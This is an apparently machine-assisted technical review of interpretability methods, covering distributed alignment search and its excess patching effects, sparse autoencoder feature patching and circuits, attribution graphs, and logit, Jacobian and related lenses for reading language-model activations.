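When all pairs share one gradient direction, the ratio of the largest effect to the whole-state effect is ½(1 + 1/cos θ), where θ is the angle between that direction and the average change in the activation. The ratio is 1.5 at 60 degrees and 3.4 at 80 degrees. On tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz measured a median angle of 79.7 degrees at the readout.

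Copying one direction can also have a larger effect than copying the whole activation if the site carries two real signals with opposite effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested for this on grammar tasks in which both the noun and its number change, for example from "senators" to "minister". Changing only the noun had an average effect of 0.00 T. When they changed only the number, so that the noun could not add a second signal, the effect of DAS still exceeded T in all 84 combinations of model and task.

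### What the training objective selects

DAS normally trains on cross-entropy, which rewards a larger effect until the model is almost certain of the source answer. This pushes the learned direction towards the top eigenvector of M. An objective with a definite target doesn't reward effects that exceed it. One such objective is the squared difference between each pair's patched effect and its total effect. Another is the loss used in CDAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026. CDAS keeps the exchange used in DAS but trains the patched run to reproduce the source run's next-token probabilities, by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions.

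Tanyel and Ayvaz compared these objectives on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They trained single directions at the readout from the same starting points and changed only the objective.

| Objective | Effect at the readout (medians) |
|---|---|
| cross-entropy | 1.64 T to 3.00 T, depending on the model |
| CDAS | 0.91 T to 1.06 T, depending on the model |
| squared error aimed at T | 3.0% away from T |

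With cross-entropy, DAS exceeded T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and reached 76% to 97% of the largest effect that Tanyel and Ayvaz found for one direction. On the tasks with two answers, the angle θ predicted this largest effect before any training, with a median error of 2.1% to 5.6% per model.

On indirect object identification with two names, DAS still exceeded T in all 13 cases when tested on sentence templates that were not in the training data. New inputs can expose a direction that fits only particular examples, but the excess comes from geometry that all inputs share.

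Cross-entropy failed to exceed T mostly on sentences with "ever" as the base answer. The models gave "ever" a probability of only 0.3% to 0.6%, so lowering that probability further with a patch hardly improved the loss. In a twenty-name version of the name task, no single direction reached T in any model, but trained subspaces of 16 or more dimensions exceeded it in every case.

Inside the network, the comparison covers 18,221 sites in the six smallest models. Each site is the last token of one region of a sentence, such as its subject or verb, at one layer. Cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them, by a median of 0.14 T. At 4,300 sites, DAS moved the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, whether the site was patched alone or together with another region of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects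 were small, with a median of 0.04 T.

Much of the excess passed through attention. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their base-run values, DAS lost 58% of its summed excess, while whole-state patching lost 10% of its summed effect. One likely route is through a head that attends little to a site and doesn't read the direction in which the runs differ there. A learned direction can combine that difference with a direction the head does read, and so raise the head's attention to the site.

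The choice of target matters more inside the network, where a single site usually transmits only part of T. Patching in coordinates trained with squared error toward T still had a larger effect than whole-state patching, by a median of 0.09 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained toward the site's own whole-state effect instead, the excess largely disappeared. CDAS has the same problem because it also trains toward the source run's complete output. Among the 4,630 sites where whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, patching in coordinates trained with CDAS moved the output at 3,720 sites, and patching in those trained with cross-entropy did so at 4,300.

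Patching along a single direction can have a larger effect than patching the whole state, even if the direction wasn't trained. Across the sites, the average difference between the two classes had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient had 0.93 times. The direction halfway between them, which no optimiser had selected, had 2.11 times. The excess depends on the direction, and cross-entropy training tends to find directions that produce it.

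### A check for learned effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose reporting every learned effect alongside the whole-state effect at the same site.

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching, both alone and together with one other region of the same layer, and use the larger value.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training selected.
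3. If whole-state patching has no positive effect, do not treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the site.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention frozen. The table shows the results of the check on Qwen2.5-0.5B with the prompt "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". Effects are given as multiples of T.

| Site | Learned direction | Whole state | Share of the learned effect removed by freezing attention |
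|---|---|---|---|
| "sweet", layer 8 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 17% |
| "cherished", layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.10 | 89% |
| readout | 2.98 | 1 | 0% |
| "I", layer 16 | 0.05 | about 0 | 88% |

The comparison also changes how to interpret the CausalGym results, in which DAS had by far the largest effects. The median ratio of DAS's score to that of whole-state patching was between 2.1 and 3.1 at every model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz also found that the benchmark's released code swaps the token positions of the base and source prompts, which matters for 19 of the 29 tasks. After they corrected this, the linear probes and the difference of means scored close to whole-state patching on those tasks, while DAS still exceeded it on all 19. Some of the published gap between DAS and the simpler methods therefore came from this error, and DAS's remaining lead is an effect beyond what the site normally transmits.

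The check measures only the size of an effect. In the three-neuron network of Makelov and colleagues, the disputed direction has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so it would pass the check. The reference can also be too low, because it doesn't include effects that depend on three or more regions of the sentence together.

The theory behind the check is a first-order approximation. At the readout, it predicted the whole-state effect with a median error per model of 0.05% to 3.8%. It was less accurate for Gemma-2-9B, which limits its logits with a smooth cap. In that model, the largest measured effect exceeded the predicted maximum in 47 of 71 tasks, but in none after Tanyel and Ayvaz removed the cap. Inside the networks, the effect of DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 sites, mostly through attention. The check does not depend on the approximation, because it compares two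 measured effects.

### What "orthogonal" presupposes

The sum rule holds even when the directions aren't perpendicular. For any invertible W, let the reading directions aᵢ be its rows and the writing directions vᵢ be the columns of W⁻¹. The products vᵢaᵢᵀ add up to W⁻¹W, the identity matrix, so the first-order effects (wᵀvᵢ)(aᵢᵀΔ) add up to wᵀΔ. However, the limit on a single direction's effect requires perpendicular directions. Otherwise, a and v can vary separately as long as aᵀv = 1, so one coordinate can have an effect of any size.

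Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the units of the axes. Suppose we multiply the second coordinate of every activation by s and adjust the later computation so that the output stays the same. The writing direction v = (1, 1) becomes (1, s), and an orthogonal patch in the new coordinates also reads along (1, s). In the original coordinates, its reading direction is

a = (1, s²)/(1 + s²).

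The next table uses the earlier example, with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). The last column gives the largest eigenvalue, calculated with the formula in the new coordinates, where Δ is still (1, 0) and the gradient is (1, 1/s).

| s | Reading direction for v = (1, 1) | Effect of this patch | Whole-state effect | Largest effect of any one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | (0.8, 0.2) | 1.6 | 1 | 1.618 |
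| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1.207 |
| 2 | (0.2, 0.8) | 0.4 | 1 | 1.059 |

All three rows describe the same two runs and the same output. As s approaches zero, the largest effect grows without limit, and as s increases, it approaches 1. Tanyel and Ayvaz write that the network fixes the range of effects a part can have. That is true once we have chosen how to measure angles, which they do with the ordinary inner product in the activation's own coordinates.

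The architecture partly supports that choice. Before a transformer layer reads the residual stream, a normalisation step rescales the vector according to its length in the model's own coordinates. Stretching the axes, unlike rotating them, changes this length and so would require a different normalisation step. The computation therefore uses the ordinary inner product, but this doesn't imply that different concepts lie at right angles.

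We can also measure angles using the spread of the activations, as ROME's reading direction does implicitly. If we rescale the keys to have the same average squared size in every direction and then patch orthogonally along k\*, the reading direction in the original coordinates is C⁻¹k\* divided by k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*, exactly as in ROME. The result then depends on the text used to estimate C instead of on the units of the axes.

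### States that the model never produces

The coordinates also determine which new states a patch can create. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with natural activations that fill a disc of radius r centred at the origin. If the source activation is (r, 0) and the base activation is (0, r), copying the first coordinate from the source into the base gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and outside the disc. Such swaps always stay inside the set of natural activations only if that set is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Rotating the coordinates can leave the box's sides no longer parallel to the axes, so that some swaps land outside it.

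Grant and colleagues also compared patched and natural activations for three common methods: adding the difference between two averages, replacing an activation with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and Boundless DAS. For all three, the patched activations differed from the natural ones by more than a natural baseline. Such differences do not by themselves make the results wrong, and Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless ones from harmful ones.

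A departure from normal activations is harmless for many purposes if later layers don't respond to it. The simplest case is a change that the next weight matrix maps to zero. Another is a change in the size of a coordinate when later layers depend only on its sign. Changing the coordinate from 3 to 1 may create a combination of values that never occurs in a normal run, but the output stays the same. Whether a departure is harmless also depends on the claim being tested. A change that doesn't affect a matrix's output can still mislead someone studying the individual products inside the multiplication.

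For the harmful kind, Grant and colleagues construct a network with four inputs and three hidden units:

- u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the sum of the units is positive, the network outputs class A. The patch adds the difference between the average class-A and class-B activations, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to each class-B activation.

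| Activation | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| class A, (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| class A, (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| class B, (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| class B, (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first class-B activation, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| second class-B activation, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patches change the decision to class A. The first does so only through u₃, which is zero for all four natural activations, so its success is no evidence of how the network normally recognises class A. The second works through u₁, which the network uses for class A.

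Grant and colleagues suggest projecting a patched activation onto the nearest mixture of natural class-A activations. In this example, both patches project onto (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), where all three units are zero. The projection therefore removes both the misleading effect of the first patch and the effect of the second.

A departure can also appear harmless until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a high enough context value switches the decision to a third class. The switch happens above 0.75 after the first patch, but only above 1.25 with the natural activations. Tests that use only context values up to 0.75 would miss the difference.

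Grant and colleagues also tried to prevent departures from natural activations during training. They added a penalty to Boundless DAS for the distance between each patched activation and an average of natural activations with the intended variable values. A small weight on this penalty moved the patched activations closer to the natural ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). On artificial data, training on a version of the penalty alone reduced the measured divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases, and the learned coordinates transferred better to new classes. However, the penalty discourages harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and even a small departure can activate a hidden pathway.

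### Maps that need not be linear

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear coordinates. A more general version of DAS replaces the rotation with an invertible map φ. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any invertible map, every algorithm that solves a task passes the interchange tests on every network that meets these conditions:

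1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate and leave at least one spare in every layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The map can work like a lookup table. Suppose the algorithm has a variable V, and φ sends the activation for input 1 to (V = 0, rest = 1) and the activation for input 2 to (V = 1, rest = 2). Copying V from the second run into the first gives (V = 1, rest = 1). Neither input produces this combination, so we can choose φ⁻¹ to send it to any unused activation, including one that makes the network give the answer the algorithm predicts. The third condition guarantees that such an activation exists. Repeating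 this for every exchange produces a perfect IIA, even if nothing in the network normally works like V.

Sutter and colleagues call this construction a form of extreme overfitting. The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map from limited data. The second condition almost surely holds for a transformer with random weights and exact arithmetic, but the third can fail when the final layer is too narrow for the vocabulary.

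Sutter and colleagues tested what training can find, using reversible neural networks as the non-linear maps. On the task of comparing two pairs of objects, linear maps did worse at the third layer of a small network, as in the original DAS experiments. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly at every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the kind of map. In a network with random weights, the most flexible map still reached an IIA above 80%. One proposed algorithm, which stores a copy of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. They attribute this to the limited capacity of the maps they trained.

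They also tested Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The proposed algorithm stores the order of the names and uses it to choose the answer. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. These models violate the fifth condition, so the theorem does not cover this result. In the largest model, which began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training. The scores of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy.

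Sutter and colleagues say that they cannot formally justify the intuition that this pattern favours linear maps. They also note that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. In another experiment, they used different names in the training and test sentences, and the non-linear map then had a low IIA, so a test with new names can expose a map that has learned the task for particular names. They advise restricting φ to linear maps where there is reason to think that the model represents the variable linearly, and otherwise weighing the map's accuracy against its complexity.

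It is still unclear how often a linear map would miss a real variable. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do use clearly non-linear representations.

Restricting φ to linear maps doesn't guarantee a faithful result either. Tanyel and Ayvaz obtained their excess effects with single directions, the simplest linear case. *Parasite Features* shows that linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that together they imitate a proposed variable. It also shows that more flexible maps increase this risk. In one test, a more flexible map made the gender of a sentence's subject control the number of its verb. The paper still recommends trying more flexible maps on difficult tasks when simple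 ones fail, because a model that contains such an imitation may also represent the real variable non-linearly.

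## Patching the features of a sparse autoencoder

DAS trains its coordinates on the behaviour that the experimenter wants to explain, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from activations alone. Researchers can then patch these features one at a time. The motivation for SAEs is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons and so spreads each concept over many of them. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) gives superposition as one reason why single neurons often respond to a mixture of unrelated concepts.

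### Encoding and decoding

For an activation h, the SAE's encoder computes a value for each feature i,

f_i(h) = max(0, e_iᵀh + c_i),

and its decoder adds up the feature directions v_i in these amounts. The full decomposition is

h = Σ f_i(h) v_i + b + ε(h),

where b is a constant vector and ε(h) is the error, the part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce. Training minimises the size of the error plus a penalty on the feature values, which drives most of them to zero. Some versions enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values, and a JumpReLU SAE sets a value to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that feature.

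The dictionary usually has many more directions than the activation has coordinates; *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used 64 times as many for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The directions therefore can't all be perpendicular, and many different combinations of them add up to the same activation. The encoder determines which combination the SAE uses.

### The patch

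To patch a set S of features, the experimenter runs the encoder on both activations, replaces the base run's values for the features in S with the source run's, decodes, and adds back the base run's error. The result is

h_b + Σ (f_i(h_s) − f_i(h_b)) v_i,

with the sum over the features in S. Keeping the base run's error means that a patch of no features changes nothing. It also means that a patch of all features doesn't reproduce h_s, because the patched activation still contains the wrong error.

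If a feature is active in both runs, the amount added is e_iᵀ(h_s − h_b). This is a patch along a single coordinate, with the encoder's vector e_i as the reading direction and the decoder's vector v_i as the writing direction. If the feature is active in only one run, the amount also depends on the threshold. Because e_iᵀv_i need not equal 1, running the encoder on the patched activation may not return the copied value.

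### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a site has two coordinates, x and y, and an SAE has three features, with b = 0.

| Feature | Writing direction | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | max(0, x − 0.75y) |
| 2 | (0, 1) | max(0, y − 1.33x) |
| 3 | (0.6, 0.8) | max(0, x + y − 2) |

The factor 1.33 stands for 4/3. The source activation is (3, 4), which the SAE encodes as 5 units of feature 3 with no error. The base activation is (1, 0.4), which it encodes as 0.7 units of feature 1 with an error of (0.3, 0.4). The network's output is x.

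| Part copied from the source run | Patched activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| feature 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | −0.7 |
| feature 2 | (1, 0.4) | 0 |
| feature 3 | (4, 4.4) | +3 |
| error | (0.7, 0) | −0.3 |
| all three features | (3.3, 4.4) | +2.3 |
| all three features and the error | (3, 4) | +2 |

The effects of the features and the error sum to the whole-state effect of +2, as the effects of a complete set of coordinates always do to first order. The effects of the features alone do not sum to +2. After feature 3 is patched, the encoder would give it a value of 6.4 instead of 5.

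Without feature 3, the dictionary's remaining two directions are perpendicular, and the SAE can reconstruct both activations exactly by setting feature 1 to x and feature 2 to y. Copying feature 1 now gives (3, 0.4) and a change of +2. The effect has changed sign, although the writing direction and the two runs are the same as before. With the larger dictionary, feature 1 is zero in the source run because feature 3 accounts for the whole activation. A feature's direction therefore doesn't determine the effect of patching it, because the amount copied depends on the other features in the dictionary.

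### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues searched for circuits made of SAE features instead of heads or neurons. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M, and treated each feature and each error vector as a separate node in the computation.

1. Take two prompts that differ in grammatical number, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measure the difference in log-probability between "are" and "is".
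2. Estimate the effect of patching each node, using gradients averaged over ten points between the two activations.
3. Keep the nodes whose average effect exceeds a threshold, and select the connections between them in a similar way.
4. Replace every node outside this circuit with its average value and measure how much of the model's performance remains.

The last step gives a faithfulness score, which is 1 for the full model and 0 when averages replace every node. The tasks covered four kinds of sentence, from those with a simple subject, such as "The parents", to those with a clause after the subject, such as "The athlete that the managers like".

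Marks and colleagues also report results for Gemma-2-2B in the 2025 version of their paper. About 100 nodes in Pythia and 500 in Gemma accounted for most of the performance, whereas explaining even half of it took about 1,500 neurons in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma. These figures leave out the first third of each circuit, where the components mostly handle specific words that differ between the training and test sentences.

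The comparison favours features because each error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector. When Marks and colleagues removed the residual stream's error nodes, performance dropped severely, and no number of features could fully restore it. Removing only the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. The opposite test gives stronger evidence for features. Disabling a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance even with every error node left in place, while achieving the same result with neurons required disabling hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

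The circuits that people have interpreted are smaller. To keep the labelling manageable, Marks and colleagues studied a Pythia circuit of 86 nodes for sentences with a clause between the subject and the verb. Its faithfulness was only 0.21. Some of its features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the clause and help carry the subject's number to that point.

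They also tested whether the features were useful for changing a model. They trained a classifier to predict profession from biographies of male professors and female nurses, so it could predict perfectly from gender alone. In a method they call SHIFT, a person inspected the 67 features in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. The table gives accuracies in percent on a balanced set, where guessing gender at random would score 50.

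| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT, then further training | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

SHIFT needed no examples that separate gender from profession, and the person didn't have to know in advance that gender was the problem. The comparison with neurons is less fair than it looks, because a neuron circuit for the same behaviour needs many more units, so disabling 55 neurons is a smaller intervention than disabling 55 features. But Marks and colleagues could interpret essentially none of the neurons, so a person could not have chosen among them.

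### Attribution graphs

An SAE describes the activation at one site but not how an MLP computes new features from earlier ones. To model that computation, a transcoder reads an MLP's input and predicts its output as a sparse sum of features. *Circuit Tracing* uses cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen and colleagues trained them on an 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with up to 30 million features.

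Replacing all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with its largest transcoder left the most likely next token unchanged on 50% of test prompts. The replacement model used to study a single prompt therefore adds an error term at each MLP to make up the difference, and freezes the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors. It then gives exactly the original outputs, and each feature's input is a sum of contributions from earlier features, errors and tokens. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. An edge's strength depends on the earlier feature's writing directions, the later feature's reading direction and the frozen path between them. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes, and the share of the behaviour explained falls by 20%.

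The error terms guarantee the exact match, so it is no evidence that the replacement works like the model. Ameisen and colleagues therefore test the graph's predictions by intervening on the original model. They use a method they call constrained patching, in which they change the contributions of a group of features over a range of layers, hold fixed the other MLP outputs in that range and all attention weights, and let the later MLPs respond.

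The experiments usually multiply a feature's value by −1 instead of copying it from another run. The encoder never produces a negative value, so this is a stronger change than copying from any source prompt could make. For each group, the experiments also use the range of layers that lowered the output's logit most. They are better suited to checking which later features respond than to measuring how much a feature normally contributes.

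For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has one path from the name and another from the words "plays" and "sport". Suppressing the features for either "Michael Jordan" or "sport" greatly lowered the logit for "basketball" but had less effect on the other group of features, as expected if the two paths run in parallel.

For 36 + 59, the graph separates the last digit from the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91, while the same reasoning predicts 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into the particular numbers and describe their interventions overall as mostly consistent with the graphs.

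Because attention is frozen, neither the graph nor constrained patching can show effects on where the model attends. For example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model attends.

### Whether the dictionary is a privileged choice

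If SAEs recovered the features that the model itself uses, two good SAEs should find the same features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) lists several ways they can differ. A feature may split into more specific ones, a specific feature may absorb part of a general one, and training with another random seed may produce different features.

The acronym prompt has an example of splitting, in which three features respond to the word "digital" in different cases and contexts and all promote the same later features. Patching only one would understate the word's role. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand, so the units in their interventions depend on human judgement as well as on the dictionary.

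*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) gives a reason to expect splitting. It assumes that each underlying feature occupies its own subspace, perpendicular to the others, and that each dictionary entry represents only one feature. The training loss then separates into one term per feature, and each term depends on how many entries represent that feature. If a common feature has several dimensions, giving it more entries may lower the loss more than adding a rare feature that the dictionary lacks.

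The sparsity setting also affects which directions an SAE learns. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. When the SAEs were allowed fewer active features per input than the data had, they mixed correlated features and reconstructed the data better than a dictionary of the true features did at the same sparsity. Low reconstruction error is therefore not a reliable sign that an SAE has found the right directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that if two features always occur together in the data, no objective based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them.

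Even data with a single direction of variation doesn't determine the dictionary. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) considers activations of the form av, where v is a fixed unit vector and only the number a changes. Let u be a unit vector perpendicular to v, and take the two dictionary directions

d₊ = v cos θ + u sin θ and d₋ = v cos θ − u sin θ.

For positive a, giving both features the value a/(2 cos θ) reproduces av exactly, because the parts along u cancel. Two more features, pointing the opposite way, handle negative a. Replacing u with another perpendicular vector, u′, gives a second dictionary that also reproduces av exactly. At θ = 80°, no direction in one dictionary has an inner product above about 0.03 with any direction in the other.

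Intervening on the two dictionaries would give very different results. At 80°, setting one of the two active features to zero leaves ½a along v and adds a component of size 2.8a along u or u′, directions in which the data never vary. The proof shows only that such dictionaries exist for a TopK SAE, not that training finds them. A penalty on the feature values would disfavor these dictionaries, because the two active features' values sum to 5.8a, compared with a for a single feature along v.

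### What the error term carries

The error accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations of Pythia-70M. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured it in Gemma-2-2B on prompts from six tasks, using SAEs with about 16,000 features on the residual stream. It ranged from 6% of the variance after the first layer to 53% after layer 22. They kept the error fixed while setting features to zero, so intervening on the features could not affect about half of the variance at layer 22.

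Leaving out the error terms is impractical when a model contains many SAEs, because the reconstruction errors accumulate from layer to layer and nearly destroy the model's performance. But *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* points out that including the error terms favors poor SAEs. An SAE that reconstructs less of its input leaves more to the error node, so a circuit with few features can look faithful because much of its output depends on uninterpreted error vectors.

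A large effect from removing the errors doesn't prove that they contain concepts missing from the dictionary. *What is the functional role of SAE errors?* studied Gemma-2-2B on agreement across a clause. Removing the residual-stream errors from the circuit completely destroyed performance, but restoring a narrow group of features in the later middle layers completely recovered it. One explanation in the post is that the errors contain partly computed features that the SAEs detect only in later layers. If so, patching a concept in an early layer would miss information that patching it in a later layer would copy.

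### Features against neurons

SAEs did no better than neurons at isolating known variables in the earlier benchmark comparisons. *Position* (2025) argues for using them to discover unknowns instead, a task for which DAS is poorly suited because it needs a proposed variable. Ameisen and colleagues call current dictionaries imperfect and expect better methods to replace theirs, but find that even roughly labelled features reveal structure that they can then test. Unlike DAS directions, SAE directions are not tuned to produce a large effect, but the experimenter may still select the features with the largest effects afterwards, so the results must be tested on new prompts.

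Li and Subramani compared circuits of features with circuits of MLP neurons in Gemma-2-2B. They defined a task's circuit as the units that ranked in the top 10% by estimated effect on at least half of the task's prompts.

| Average over six tasks | SAE features | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| units in the task's circuit | 226 | 2,242 |
| share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 17.3% | 9.4% |
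| extra loss of accuracy from disabling a task's own circuit instead of another task's, as a percentage of the task's original accuracy | 28.3% | 29.7% |

The features gave a description about a tenth the size with nearly the same specificity. Most of their advantage in the second row came from addition, where the share was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. When three of the tasks were rerun with dictionaries four times as large, this share stayed the same for two and fell slightly for addition. Feature splitting therefore does not seem to explain why the circuits vary so much between prompts.

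On indirect object identification, setting the 256 features shared across prompts to zero left accuracy at 100%. Disabling the top features for each prompt reduced the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by more than 100,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt.

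## Lens vectors as coordinates

A lens assigns a direction to every token in the model's vocabulary, so its coordinates come with labels, whereas someone has to interpret a sparse autoencoder's features after training. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic used lens directions in a new kind of patch that swaps an activation's coordinates on two words, such as "spider" and "ant". The patch requires no second run and no training on the behaviour under study.

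### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, turns an intermediate activation into words by skipping the rest of the network. It applies the model's final normalisation and its unembedding matrix W_U directly to the residual-stream vector h at layer ℓ:

softmax(W_U norm(h)).

The logit lens gives a probability for every token. At every layer, its vector for token t is u_t, row t of the unembedding matrix W_U. The lens works well near the output, but an earlier layer may represent the same concept along a different direction.

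Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, correct for this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. If we add a small vector δ to the activation at layer ℓ and position t, the final residual stream at a position t′ (the same or a later one) changes by about Kδ, where K is the matrix of derivatives ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, called a Jacobian. K differs between prompts and positions, and the lens uses its average:

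J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t].

The average runs over all pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t and over 1,000 sequences of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h)), and the rows of W_U J_ℓ are the lens vectors. The lens vector for token t, written as a column, is v_t = J_ℓᵀu_t. Setting J_ℓ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

Suppose the later layers turn an activation (x, y) into (2y, x), and a token's unembedding vector is (1, 0). The token's score is then 2y. The J-lens vector, (0, 2), gives this score, whereas the logit lens gives x, which doesn't affect the token's score.

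*J-Space* (2026) applies both lenses to the 34-layer model Gemma-3-4b on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear among the top tokens after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. J-lens readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of a model.

Much of the measured improvement comes from including later positions. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, notes that versions of the lens restricted to the current position score only slightly better than the logit lens. Later positions matter in cases like "Michael Jordan", where a model recalls basketball at the token "Jordan" although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word.

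### Other lenses

The tuned lens uses a matrix and a constant vector at each layer, trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction. It predicts the next token better than the other two lenses at every layer, and the J-lens predicts it worst. But Gurnee and colleagues wanted to see the unspoken steps before the answer, which the tuned lens tends to skip. They tested the lenses on six kinds of prompt with a known intermediate concept. The J-lens ranked that concept highest on all six, while the tuned lens found almost nothing on two of them, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

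A map fitted to predict the output from an activation also captures the effects of anything correlated with that activation. Suppose one coordinate of the final state is h + g, where h is the activation and g comes from other tokens, and g equals 2h throughout the training text. A line fitted to predict this coordinate from h has a slope of 3, but the derivative with respect to h is 1, because changing h alone doesn't change g.

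For normally distributed inputs, the average derivative of a function equals the slope of its best-fitting line, a result called Stein's lemma. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses it to treat the J-lens as an approximate least-squares fit. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, object that real activations are far from normally distributed, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest. For x³, the average derivative and the fitted slope are both 3 if x has a standard normal distribution, but if x is always 1 or −1, the average derivative is still 3 while the fitted slope is 1.

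Three further lenses address weaknesses of the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues built a template lens for words that span several tokens, such as "blackmail". For each word, they average the activations at the end of passages where the word would naturally come next, subtract the average for all words, and multiply by the inverse covariance of the activations. ROME adjusts its reading direction in the same way.

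The *R-lens* keeps the averaging but changes how derivatives pass backwards through each layer, since errors may build up on the way to the early layers. It treats the normalisation factor as a constant and replaces the slope of an activation function with the ratio of its output to its input. It also halves the derivatives of a product ab, because each factor times its derivative gives ab, and the two factors together would otherwise get credit for 2ab. On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", "Japan" appears at layer 2 with the R-lens and at layer 14 with the J-lens. The R-lens had no advantage in the smallest models tested.

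The J++-lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey introduced in 2026, uses the same backward rules. It sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobians within each cluster, and adds up the eight averages with positive or negative weights (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, 2026). The weights are trained on tasks whose hidden step is known, so that the lens names that step. For example, when a prompt asks how many chambers the organ that pumps blood has, the hidden step is "heart".

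| Lens | Matrix applied before the unembedding | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| logit lens | identity | nothing beyond the model |
| tuned lens | trained matrix, plus a constant vector | the model's own predictions |
| J-lens | average Jacobian | unlabelled text |
| R-lens | average of modified Jacobians | unlabelled text |
| J++-lens | weighted sum of eight averages of modified Jacobians | unlabelled text and labelled tasks |

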